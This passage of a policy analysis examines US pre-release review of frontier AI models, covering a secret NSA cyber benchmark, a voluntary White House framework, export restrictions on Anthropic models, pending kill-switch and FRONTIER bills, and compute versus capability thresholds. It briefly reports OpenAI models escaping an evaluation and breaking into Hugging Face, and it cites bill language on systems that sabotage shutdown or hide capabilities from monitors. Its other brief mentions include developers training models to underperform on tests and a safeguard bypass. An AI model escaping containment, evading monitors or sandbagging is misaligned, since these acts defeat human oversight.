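
One was a classified benchmarking process to test how well a model can carry out cyber operations, with a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the director sets the threshold, decides whether a given model is above it, or both, but the order names nobody else to do either. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

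The other was a voluntary framework, designed with AI developers, through which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access

The 30 days end when the model goes to partners. A developer that follows every step shows its model first to the government, then to an agreed group of companies, and then to the public. The order does not limit how long the partner stage may last. It also sets no standard that a model must meet and does not tell officials what to do if a model alarms them.

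Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The clause limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers, including BIS's power to send letters, and states that the order creates no right enforceable in court. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the June letter a "stark contradiction" of the order. That is a fair complaint about policy, but Lutnick did not breach section 3(c), and Anthropic could not have sued under it if he had.

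The trigger is formally mixed, combining a fixed threshold on a set of tests with an official who applies it. Because the fixed part is secret, a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model is covered and has to ask. Outsiders also cannot check whether two models with the same score get the same treatment, so to them the system looks much like a purely discretionary one.

A published list of attack tasks could show hostile states what the NSA worries about, and developers could train their models to do badly on those tasks. These are reasons to keep the tests secret, but not necessarily to hide who has to take them. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials keep the tests classified and publish a separate screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they are under review.

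### GPT-5.6: a trial run

OpenAI went through a version of this process before the framework existed. It had been previewing its next model family, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials in early June. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy then asked the company to limit the release to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

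On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says more softly that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. "Approved" seems more accurate, since Axios also reported that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but had not expected that officials would have to approve every customer.

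The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was below the "Critical" level on OpenAI's own fixed criterion for dangerous cyber abilities. In tests on the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. On ExploitBench, it was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text, so officials who had spent the spring worrying about Mythos had some reason to worry about Sol. OpenAI conceded that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model. The government had no threshold of its own yet, so it and OpenAI settled the matter by negotiation.

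CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). The public release followed on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government, but a White House official replied, in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official is right about the order, which does not provide for any such permission. But OpenAI acted much as a company that needed a licence would have. It delayed a launch at the government's request, made changes during the talks and went ahead once officials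 were satisfied.

OpenAI accepted this but said publicly that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It said it was accepting the limits as the "strongest path to broader availability" while officials worked out a repeatable procedure.

### The framework nobody published

Officials met their deadline, and on August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

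The next day, White House staff briefed a handful of companies on the text. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among them, and the AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* adds Microsoft. Nolan writes that the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement. Uninvited firms had to rely on leaks, which may give the briefed companies an advantage.

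Most of what is public comes from people briefed on those meetings, cited in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. They say the text defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The order, by contrast, does not distinguish between closed and open models, and it mentions only cyber capabilities, while "national security risk" could also include biological weapons or much else. The classified benchmark may supply the missing thresholds, but if it does not, the system has hardly any fixed criteria, public or secret.

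Under the reported security terms, models under review would sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who had opened them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company that uses its unreleased models for its own research would have to do without its best one for up to a month. That would be a considerable burden, but also a safeguard, since unreleased models can do damage inside a company too. The word could equally refer to government employees, because the order calls for protection against insider risk when a developer hands over a model.

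Officials from several offices would carry out the review, with no single agency in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model lets reviewers see the safeguards that the public will get, but they then raise objections when the developer has already planned its launch and has the least time to fix anything, as OpenAI found in June.

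The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and reportedly provides that nothing in it restricts them after release. This is an odd gap, because only a review before release could prevent an open model's spread. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours when officials worried about it, but nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have already copied.

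The exclusion is easier to defend for Chinese models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," two leading Chinese models, because it depends on cooperation. Washington would have to use other powers, such as the Entity List or limits on what American companies may host. But this argument does not cover an American developer of open models, which could cooperate as easily as OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Some open-model developers did not welcome the exemption, and told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval.

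Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected to the framework's secrecy, saying a rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what it contains. By September 9, a left-right coalition was asking the White House to release the text, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The White House had not done so by September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The text was still unreleased on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

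That secrecy is hard to reconcile with what Kessler told Congress in July. According to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026), he described the restrictions on Anthropic as a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. Officials may now have such standards, but developers who have not seen them cannot follow them.

### Can a developer refuse?

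The argument that the review is compulsory starts from a remark by Kessler, the official who runs export controls. He reminded Congress that BIS had "tools at our disposal", and S&P Global reported that he was referring to companies that did not follow the pathway in the June order. He thus linked export controls to the voluntary review.

Critics who agreed on little else thought the review was not voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that the order had in practice set up an involuntary preapproval system, citing the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's rules. The left-leaning Center for American Progress accepted that no single step amounted to licensing but thought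 the steps together did. *License to model* (2026), a client note from the law firm HSF Kramer, said the real question for industry was how voluntary the review was after the June letter.

The government can reasonably reply that the review is voluntary, because the order contains no penalty for staying out and section 3(c) rules out reading one into it. Just Security argued in June that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt.

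Developers also have their own reasons to take part. They get help from people who know how foreign hackers work, and they can tell customers that the government has tested the product. If something goes wrong later, they share the blame with the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026, a month before the order, CAISI announced that it was expanding such collaborations (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

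This reply is convincing about testing but less so about delay. The earlier agreements show that companies will let officials examine a model, but not that they will let officials hold up a launch or pick the first customers. OpenAI did both but made clear that it would rather not have. It explained that a limited preview was the best path to a wide release, which suggests it expected refusing to delay that release further. Anthropic's models were still under export controls when OpenAI wrote that.

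A letter that BIS sent purely to punish a developer for declining to join a voluntary programme would be unlawful, because refusal is not one of the risks that § 744.22 covers. But a court would seldom get to rule on such a letter. Just Security's confidence in the courts is sound for a permit system that the government sets up openly, but the government does not need such a system if a developer believes that a letter might follow a refusal.

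Joining the review also does not protect a company from later restrictions, since the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 after helping to test it. A real licence would at least have specified what Anthropic could sell and until when.

The pressure to take part also works only on companies that the US government can hurt. One source told Axios that firms were taking part to stay in the government's "good graces", and that China did not care about that. The Congressional Research Service said the order's review would have gaps if major developers declined to join, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the time allowed was too short to find the risks. The review is voluntary in law, but probably not in practice for the few large American companies that sell closed models. Other developers may be free to decline in practice too, or may not have access to the review at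 all.

### The senators' questions

Five Democratic senators pressed the administration on this point in an August 3 letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) to six officials, including Lutnick, Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. They asked nine questions and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

The senators' most pointed question was about changes that officials ask a developer to make to a model, formally or informally, when refusing might lead to an export control. They asked what the legal basis for such demands was, and how officials were recording them under federal records and freedom of information laws. Unlike an order that BIS puts in a letter, a phone call about GPT-5.6 may leave no record that Congress or a court could later examine.

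The senators also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and what a company could do if it disagreed with a finding. Section 3 provides for neither. The senators accepted that officials might have had real concerns in June, and they wanted the government to be able to restrict dangerous models quickly. But they thought a predictable process needed an act of Congress.

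### What Congress has proposed

Two House bills introduced on July 23, 2026 would create emergency powers over AI models, and an older Senate bill would require models to be evaluated before release.

| Measure | Models covered | What triggers government action | Government power | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Above a secret cyber threshold | The developer volunteers | Test for up to 30 days and help choose early partners | None |
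| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Over $100 million of computing power to develop, from firms earning at least $500 million a year from the technology | A "covered incident" has occurred | Order a proportionate response, up to shutdown | $20 million a day for defying an order, $2 million a day for other breaches |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | An imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict the model for 45 days, then 90 | $10 million per violation per day for breaching an order |
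| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The developer wants to deploy | Bar deployment unless the developer complies with an evaluation programme | $1 million a day |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large developers to be able to throttle or shut down their systems. According to the Office of Representative Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown of a system that *can* cause catastrophic harm. The text is narrower. The Secretary must first determine that a covered incident *has occurred*. The bill lists four kinds:

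- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- control is lost, for instance because the system pursues a goal that its developer did not intend

None of these fits the June dispute, in which people had tricked a model into helping them and nobody had reported any harm. The bill would therefore not have authorised an order like Lutnick's. It might not cover the incident its sponsors cite in its favour either. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Office of Representative Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) presents this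 as a warning shot, but the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that its models were being tested throughout. The government would answer that a test stops being structured once the model has left it. That is the better reading, but the sponsors could easily remove the doubt by clarifying the bill's wording.

A company under such an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force meanwhile, but the company could challenge it in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. ECRA does not provide any of these steps for the recipient of an export letter.

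The FRONTIER Act comes closer to replacing the June letter. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored it with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of them, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it, rather than in the national security apparatus. The bill would mainly change the procedure, since it would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, the same official who signed the June letter.

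The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the procedure for issuing and challenging orders. After a preliminary determination, the Secretary could issue a provisional order that would expire after 45 days. The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too close to wait. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

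Lutnick would have struggled to meet this standard in June. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If the danger is that the model helps with a cyberweapon, that help must not be publicly available elsewhere. Anthropic's tests would have been directly relevant to that condition, because weaker public models did the same work in them. But the bill might not have brought Fable 5 back sooner, since a provisional order can last 45 days and the June controls lasted 18.

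The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That clause is plainly meant to stop officials from using other powers, but it may not cover export letters like Lutnick's. His letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, which a future Secretary could argue is a different ground. If Congress wants to end the use of export letters on AI models, it would do better to mention the letters explicitly.

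The Senate bill is the only one of the three that would legally require pre-release review. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Energy Department would run the evaluation programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill's definition of deployment includes releasing an open-source system, so it would cover the models that the White House framework leaves out.

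None of these bills was close to becoming law in the autumn of 2026. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

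## What are the fixed and mixed alternatives?

Two of the three bills in Congress would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Biden administration first used that threshold in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. California, New York and Illinois have since put it into law, and the European Union has adopted a threshold one-tenth as high. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for any of these definitions.

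Lawmakers use such numbers as a stand-in for danger, which they cannot measure directly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the think tank Institute for Law & AI, uses an example from legal philosophy. The rule "Speed Limit 55" is much easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. The rule is worth having as long as speed and danger stay linked, but technology can break such a link. In 1992 Congress wrote detailed rules for digital audio tape recorders, which it expected every household to buy, and left out recordings stored on computer drives. Households bought MP3 players instead, and a court found that the rules did not cover them.

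### Counting training operations

A training operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, that a computer performs while a model learns. The thresholds apply to the total number of operations, not the speed of the computer.

Engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter then takes about four more.

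Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but less than 40 percent of California's 10²⁶. Reaching California's threshold would take roughly three months on 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips if they ran at 40 percent of their rated speed.

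The formula is easy to misapply. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rules count operations the computer actually performs, so the calculation should include only the 37 billion parameters in use. That gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. Including all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

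Some questions about what counts toward a computing threshold have no clear answer. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether a developer should count the computing used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a failed training run, and what to do about a model that keeps learning after release. A regulator can settle each question by definition, and some have. California counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and the European Commission's guidelines count the generation of artificial data. But regulators may choose different definitions, so the same model could be above 10²⁶ operations in one state and below it in another.

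### What the compute rules require

| Rule | Threshold | Further condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None, but the developer may rebut | The developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Strictest duties only for developers with revenue of $500 million or more | The developer must publish its safety framework, report on new models and report incidents |
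| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | 10²⁶ | As in California | Similar to California |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | 10²⁶ | Only weights that the developer had not published | The developer would have needed a licence to export the weights |

None of these rules makes a developer wait for government approval before releasing a model. California's law aims to produce evidence for later policy. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes it as letting companies design their own risk practices while giving public bodies some power to check their claims. A badly placed threshold does less harm in such a law than in a licensing system.

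According to Maldonado, New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's law, with a second threshold of $100 million in computing costs and coverage of distilled models. The March amendments replaced both with California's wording. The law is now simpler for companies that operate in both states, but a small model distilled from a large one can fall outside it, even if it has much of the larger model's ability.

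The Diffusion Rule was the only attempt to put a compute threshold for models into export law. It would have required licences worldwide for the weights of the largest closed models, though BIS planned to exempt any closed model weaker than the best open one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which rescinded the rule, notes that the government had never enforced it. No record therefore exists of how such a control would have worked.

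The November rule went back to controlling hardware. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent out "significant volumes" of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

### Writing and testing a capability threshold

A capability threshold describes an ability that a model should not have, or should have only with strong safeguards. Some developers specify these abilities in advance, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One example is the ability to help people with a basic technical background create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

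The developer then needs a test. For a biological attack, the Forum suggests having novices simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and measuring how much the model raises their success rate. Suppose that 2 out of 20 succeed without it and 5 out of 20 with it. The rate rises by 15 percentage points, or by a factor of 2.5, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. Someone has to decide beforehand which measure of the increase matters and how large it must be, and also judge whether success in a harmless simulation is good evidence about a real attack.

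Testers also have to decide how hard to try. A model often does better with a cleverer prompt, software tools or more time to think, so a low score can mean that the model is incapable or that the testers gave up early. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about an older Anthropic model, criticized a test by British officials on these grounds, because they seemed to have had only shallow access. The post noted that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off, which better shows what a determined attacker could do. Users have far more time than official testers and can apply techniques that nobody knew at the time of the test. Even extensive testing can miss weaknesses. In June 2026, Amazon's researchers found their bypass within days of an Anthropic release that had followed thousands of hours of testing.

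Even a company applying its own threshold to its own models needs judgment. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. On November 9, 2026, the company wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's overall research. A regulator that wrote "doubles the pace of progress" into law would have to choose between those readings, and the law would have applied that week under only one of them.

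Lawmakers can also set a threshold for harm instead of ability. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The numbers are precise, but an official would still have to predict the harm and decide what counts as imminent. Much of the June dispute was about such predictions.

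Ball and Ramakrishnan worry instead that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for one. The public relies heavily on developers' own research into what their models can do, so this could leave everyone knowing less. Mandatory testing by outsiders would reduce the problem but not remove it, because outsiders learn a good deal from the developer about where to look.

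Capability tests are still the only fixed criteria that measure something close to the actual concern. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, accepts that many governance proposals depend on accurate evaluations but warns that evaluations are not on track to meet that need. Outsiders could at least argue about the flaws in a published test, which they cannot do with the NSA's classified threshold.

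### How the criteria have aged

The compute thresholds were based on the assumption that a more capable model would need a larger training run, which was already in doubt by late 2024. In September 2024, OpenAI released its o1 models, which improved by learning to reason at length before answering. Later that month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell outside the bill. Much of the new ability came from computing that the model used while answering, which a training threshold does not count. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that this shift could undermine frontier AI laws just as governments were writing them.

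The clearest evidence came in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. According to the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes training after the main run, so the low numbers do not come from leaving out the later stages.

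This is a serious failure for a law whose only trigger is 10²⁶. California could not assume that a leading model from one of the world's most advanced developers was a "frontier model" under its own law. Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the law would have covered Mythos and Fable, the two models that Lutnick restricted in June. A reply in the same thread points out that they may still have been above the line.

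Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a post that relying on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone had kept the July break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Mission Local also reported in Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that California's SB 53 had not covered the incident. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it afterwards, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

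Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. An argument that adds to a company's own burden deserves some credit. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like to hear that a company uses its chips more efficiently than its rivals.

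Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would make up for about two years of algorithmic progress, after which legislators would have to lower it again. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a given level of performance falls: by half every eight months, by a factor of three a year, and by a factor of about four a year. At those rates, it falls tenfold in 20 to 27 months.

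The same threshold can also cover too much. Maldonado writes that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If public estimates of computing are generally as inflated as McCandlish says they are for Claude, the real numbers will be lower. But the number will probably still rise, since chips keep getting cheaper. By 2030 a rule at 10²⁶ could cover mediocre models just because they are large, while missing excellent models that are smaller.

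Thresholds based on test scores become outdated in a different way, because models approach the highest score they can get. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, when the test came out in 2020. GPT-4 had scored 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 percent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly get above 93 percent without cheating. A rule that set its threshold at 85 percent in 2020 would have covered no models for years and then nearly every leading one. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

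Whether this ageing matters depends on the rule's purpose. If lawmakers want to watch the few most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as the field advances. The EU, for example, defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. If lawmakers want to prevent a specific harm, such as a novice making a pathogen, the threshold should stay where it is even when fifty models pass it. The pathogen is just as deadly however many models can help make it, although restricting the fifty-first model may achieve little.

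Developers have recently discussed a newer measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first and largest stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each developer adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, though he also saw drawbacks. Unlike a count of operations, loss improves when a developer makes the first stage more efficient. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code, so a regulator using loss alone would miss some abilities that worried officials in June.

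### Is compute still useful as a first filter?

Compute has practical advantages that capability tests lack. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how many operations it will use, but capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. Officials can compare the developer's figure with its chips, cloud bills and electricity use. They do not need to agree on which abilities are dangerous, and they can leave thousands of university projects and small companies alone.

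These advantages matter most when crossing the threshold leads only to closer examination. The developer of a harmless model that crosses it then has to do some extra testing, so lawmakers can set the threshold low. If crossing it meant a ban or a long delay, the same threshold would be much too crude. McCandlish wants regulators to look at capabilities and at how quickly AI is speeding up research, but he also wants to keep a compute threshold and lower it, which is consistent with using compute as a filter.

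This defence is convincing for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and fairly weak for one of 10²⁶. A later test can clear a harmless model that the threshold caught, but it cannot catch a dangerous model that fell below the threshold and was never tested. Compute also does not measure safeguards. A compute threshold would have treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, because they share an underlying model. The flaw that Amazon found was in the filters around the model, so counting training operations would not have revealed it.

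A filter therefore needs some way to add models that it misses and remove those it catches by mistake.

### Designation under the EU AI Act

The EU's rule combines a fixed threshold with discretion. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so a developer planning a large training run may have to notify the Commission before the run finishes.

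The developer can use that notification to argue that its model is an exception. Maldonado describes the test as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The developer has to supply the evidence, and if the Commission is not persuaded, the model keeps its status. The chance to rebut is most useful to a developer that used a lot of computing power to train a disappointing model, though few companies will want to document their model's weaknesses.

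The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model, having regard to the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computing used, or a substitute such as cost or energy
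- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text and images
- results on benchmarks, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

DeepSeek-V3 shows why the Commission needs this power. On the estimate above, it used a third of the computing that triggers the presumption, but it performed about as well as leading American models when it came out. The Commission could look at its benchmark results and number of users rather than its computing.

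The criteria leave the Commission plenty of discretion, because the annex gives them no weights and sets a numerical threshold for only one. Two of them concern popularity more than ability and are of little use before release, when a model has no users. So although the presumption can apply before release, designation will often come after a model is on the market.

The procedure gives a developer much more information and recourse than an "is informed" letter does. The criteria and the list of designated models are public. A designated developer can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, and it can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Designation requires the developer to test and report, but does not itself take the model off the market. The Commission has a separate power to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The most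 useful feature of the European system is probably that it separates deciding which models deserve scrutiny from deciding which ones to stop, two decisions that Lutnick's June letter combined.

Article 51 also lets the Commission change the threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware. California has to reassess its definition every year, but only the legislature can amend it. Maldonado would have Congress ask CAISI to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. That would keep the definition current, but it would also give the officials who update it considerable discretion.

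### The encryption review

American export law has long had its own mixed system for encryption products, the export controls on which Bernstein and Junger challenged in court. The government relaxed its rules in 2000 but kept a technical review, now in § 740.17 of the EAR.

The fixed part describes the products it controls, broadly those that can encrypt data with a symmetric key (a shared secret number) longer than 56 bits. Almost all modern encryption uses longer keys than that, so the regulation sorts products further by type and sensitivity. A company can classify most ordinary products itself, export them to most of the world and send BIS an annual report. For more sensitive products, such as certain chips and software toolkits, it must first submit a classification request with technical details, which the NSA can also review.

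The company then waits 30 days, not counting any time BIS spends waiting for further information. If BIS has not objected by then, the company may export the product to most destinations, even without a reply. It can make most sales to customers in countries on a list of close allies without waiting. The most sensitive group of products includes high-capacity network equipment and tools for breaking into networks, and a company may still need individual licences to sell these to many foreign governments.

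A single review covers the product for all customers, which makes the system workable for mass-market goods. The time limit also gives officials a reason to act, because the product can go ahead if they don't respond in time. Under Lutnick's letter, Fable 5 stayed offline as long as officials didn't respond. The executive order of June 2 also uses a 30-day period, but it doesn't specify what a developer can do if the period ends while officials are still worried.

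Congress could copy this for AI by requiring a developer above a fixed threshold to submit its model, then allowing release after 30 days unless the government objected in writing. The analogy is limited because a key length is fixed and listed in a specification, while a model's abilities are found only through testing, and users may discover new ones after release. Developers also update models far more often than a network equipment maker redesigns a router. A single review could not cover everything a model might later do, so officials would need a limited power to reopen the review.

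### A temporary category for new technology

BIS created the 0Y521 series in 2012 for items that should be controlled but are not yet on the Commerce Control List. The Y is replaced by a letter for the type of item, so software goes under 0D521. Commerce must find that an item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify controlling it. The State and Defense departments must agree.

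BIS uses its judgment to decide whether to add an item, but the result is a published rule. BIS describes the item in the regulations, and every exporter then needs a licence to send it anywhere except Canada. The control expires after a year unless BIS moves the item to a permanent entry or extends the temporary one. BIS can extend the temporary entry twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed the control to an international export-control group. Any later extension requires a finding by the Under Secretary who runs BIS.

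In January 2020, BIS used the category for a kind of AI software that trains a neural network to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. The rule took effect the day it was published, and public comments came afterwards. BIS described the software by its functions, including the way a user marks examples for the network to learn from, so exporters could compare their products with the text. BIS renewed the control in 2021 and again in 2022, and because of the time limit, officials had to justify each extension in public.

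This category was available in June 2026, and it would have dealt with several complaints about the letter. Other departments would have had to agree, competitors with similar models would have faced the same rule, and the control would have had an end date. But officials would have had to describe the dangerous feature of Fable 5 in general terms within hours, when they had not managed to explain it to Anthropic. Their description might have been so vague that it restricted half the industry, or so precise that it covered only a single jailbreak. The category also would not have settled whether using a model over the internet is an export, since it changes which items need a licence and not what counts as exporting them.

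For a less urgent case, a temporary entry is a better precedent than the letter. BIS knew about Claude Mythos Preview's abilities from April, so it probably had time to draft one.

### Regulating the developer

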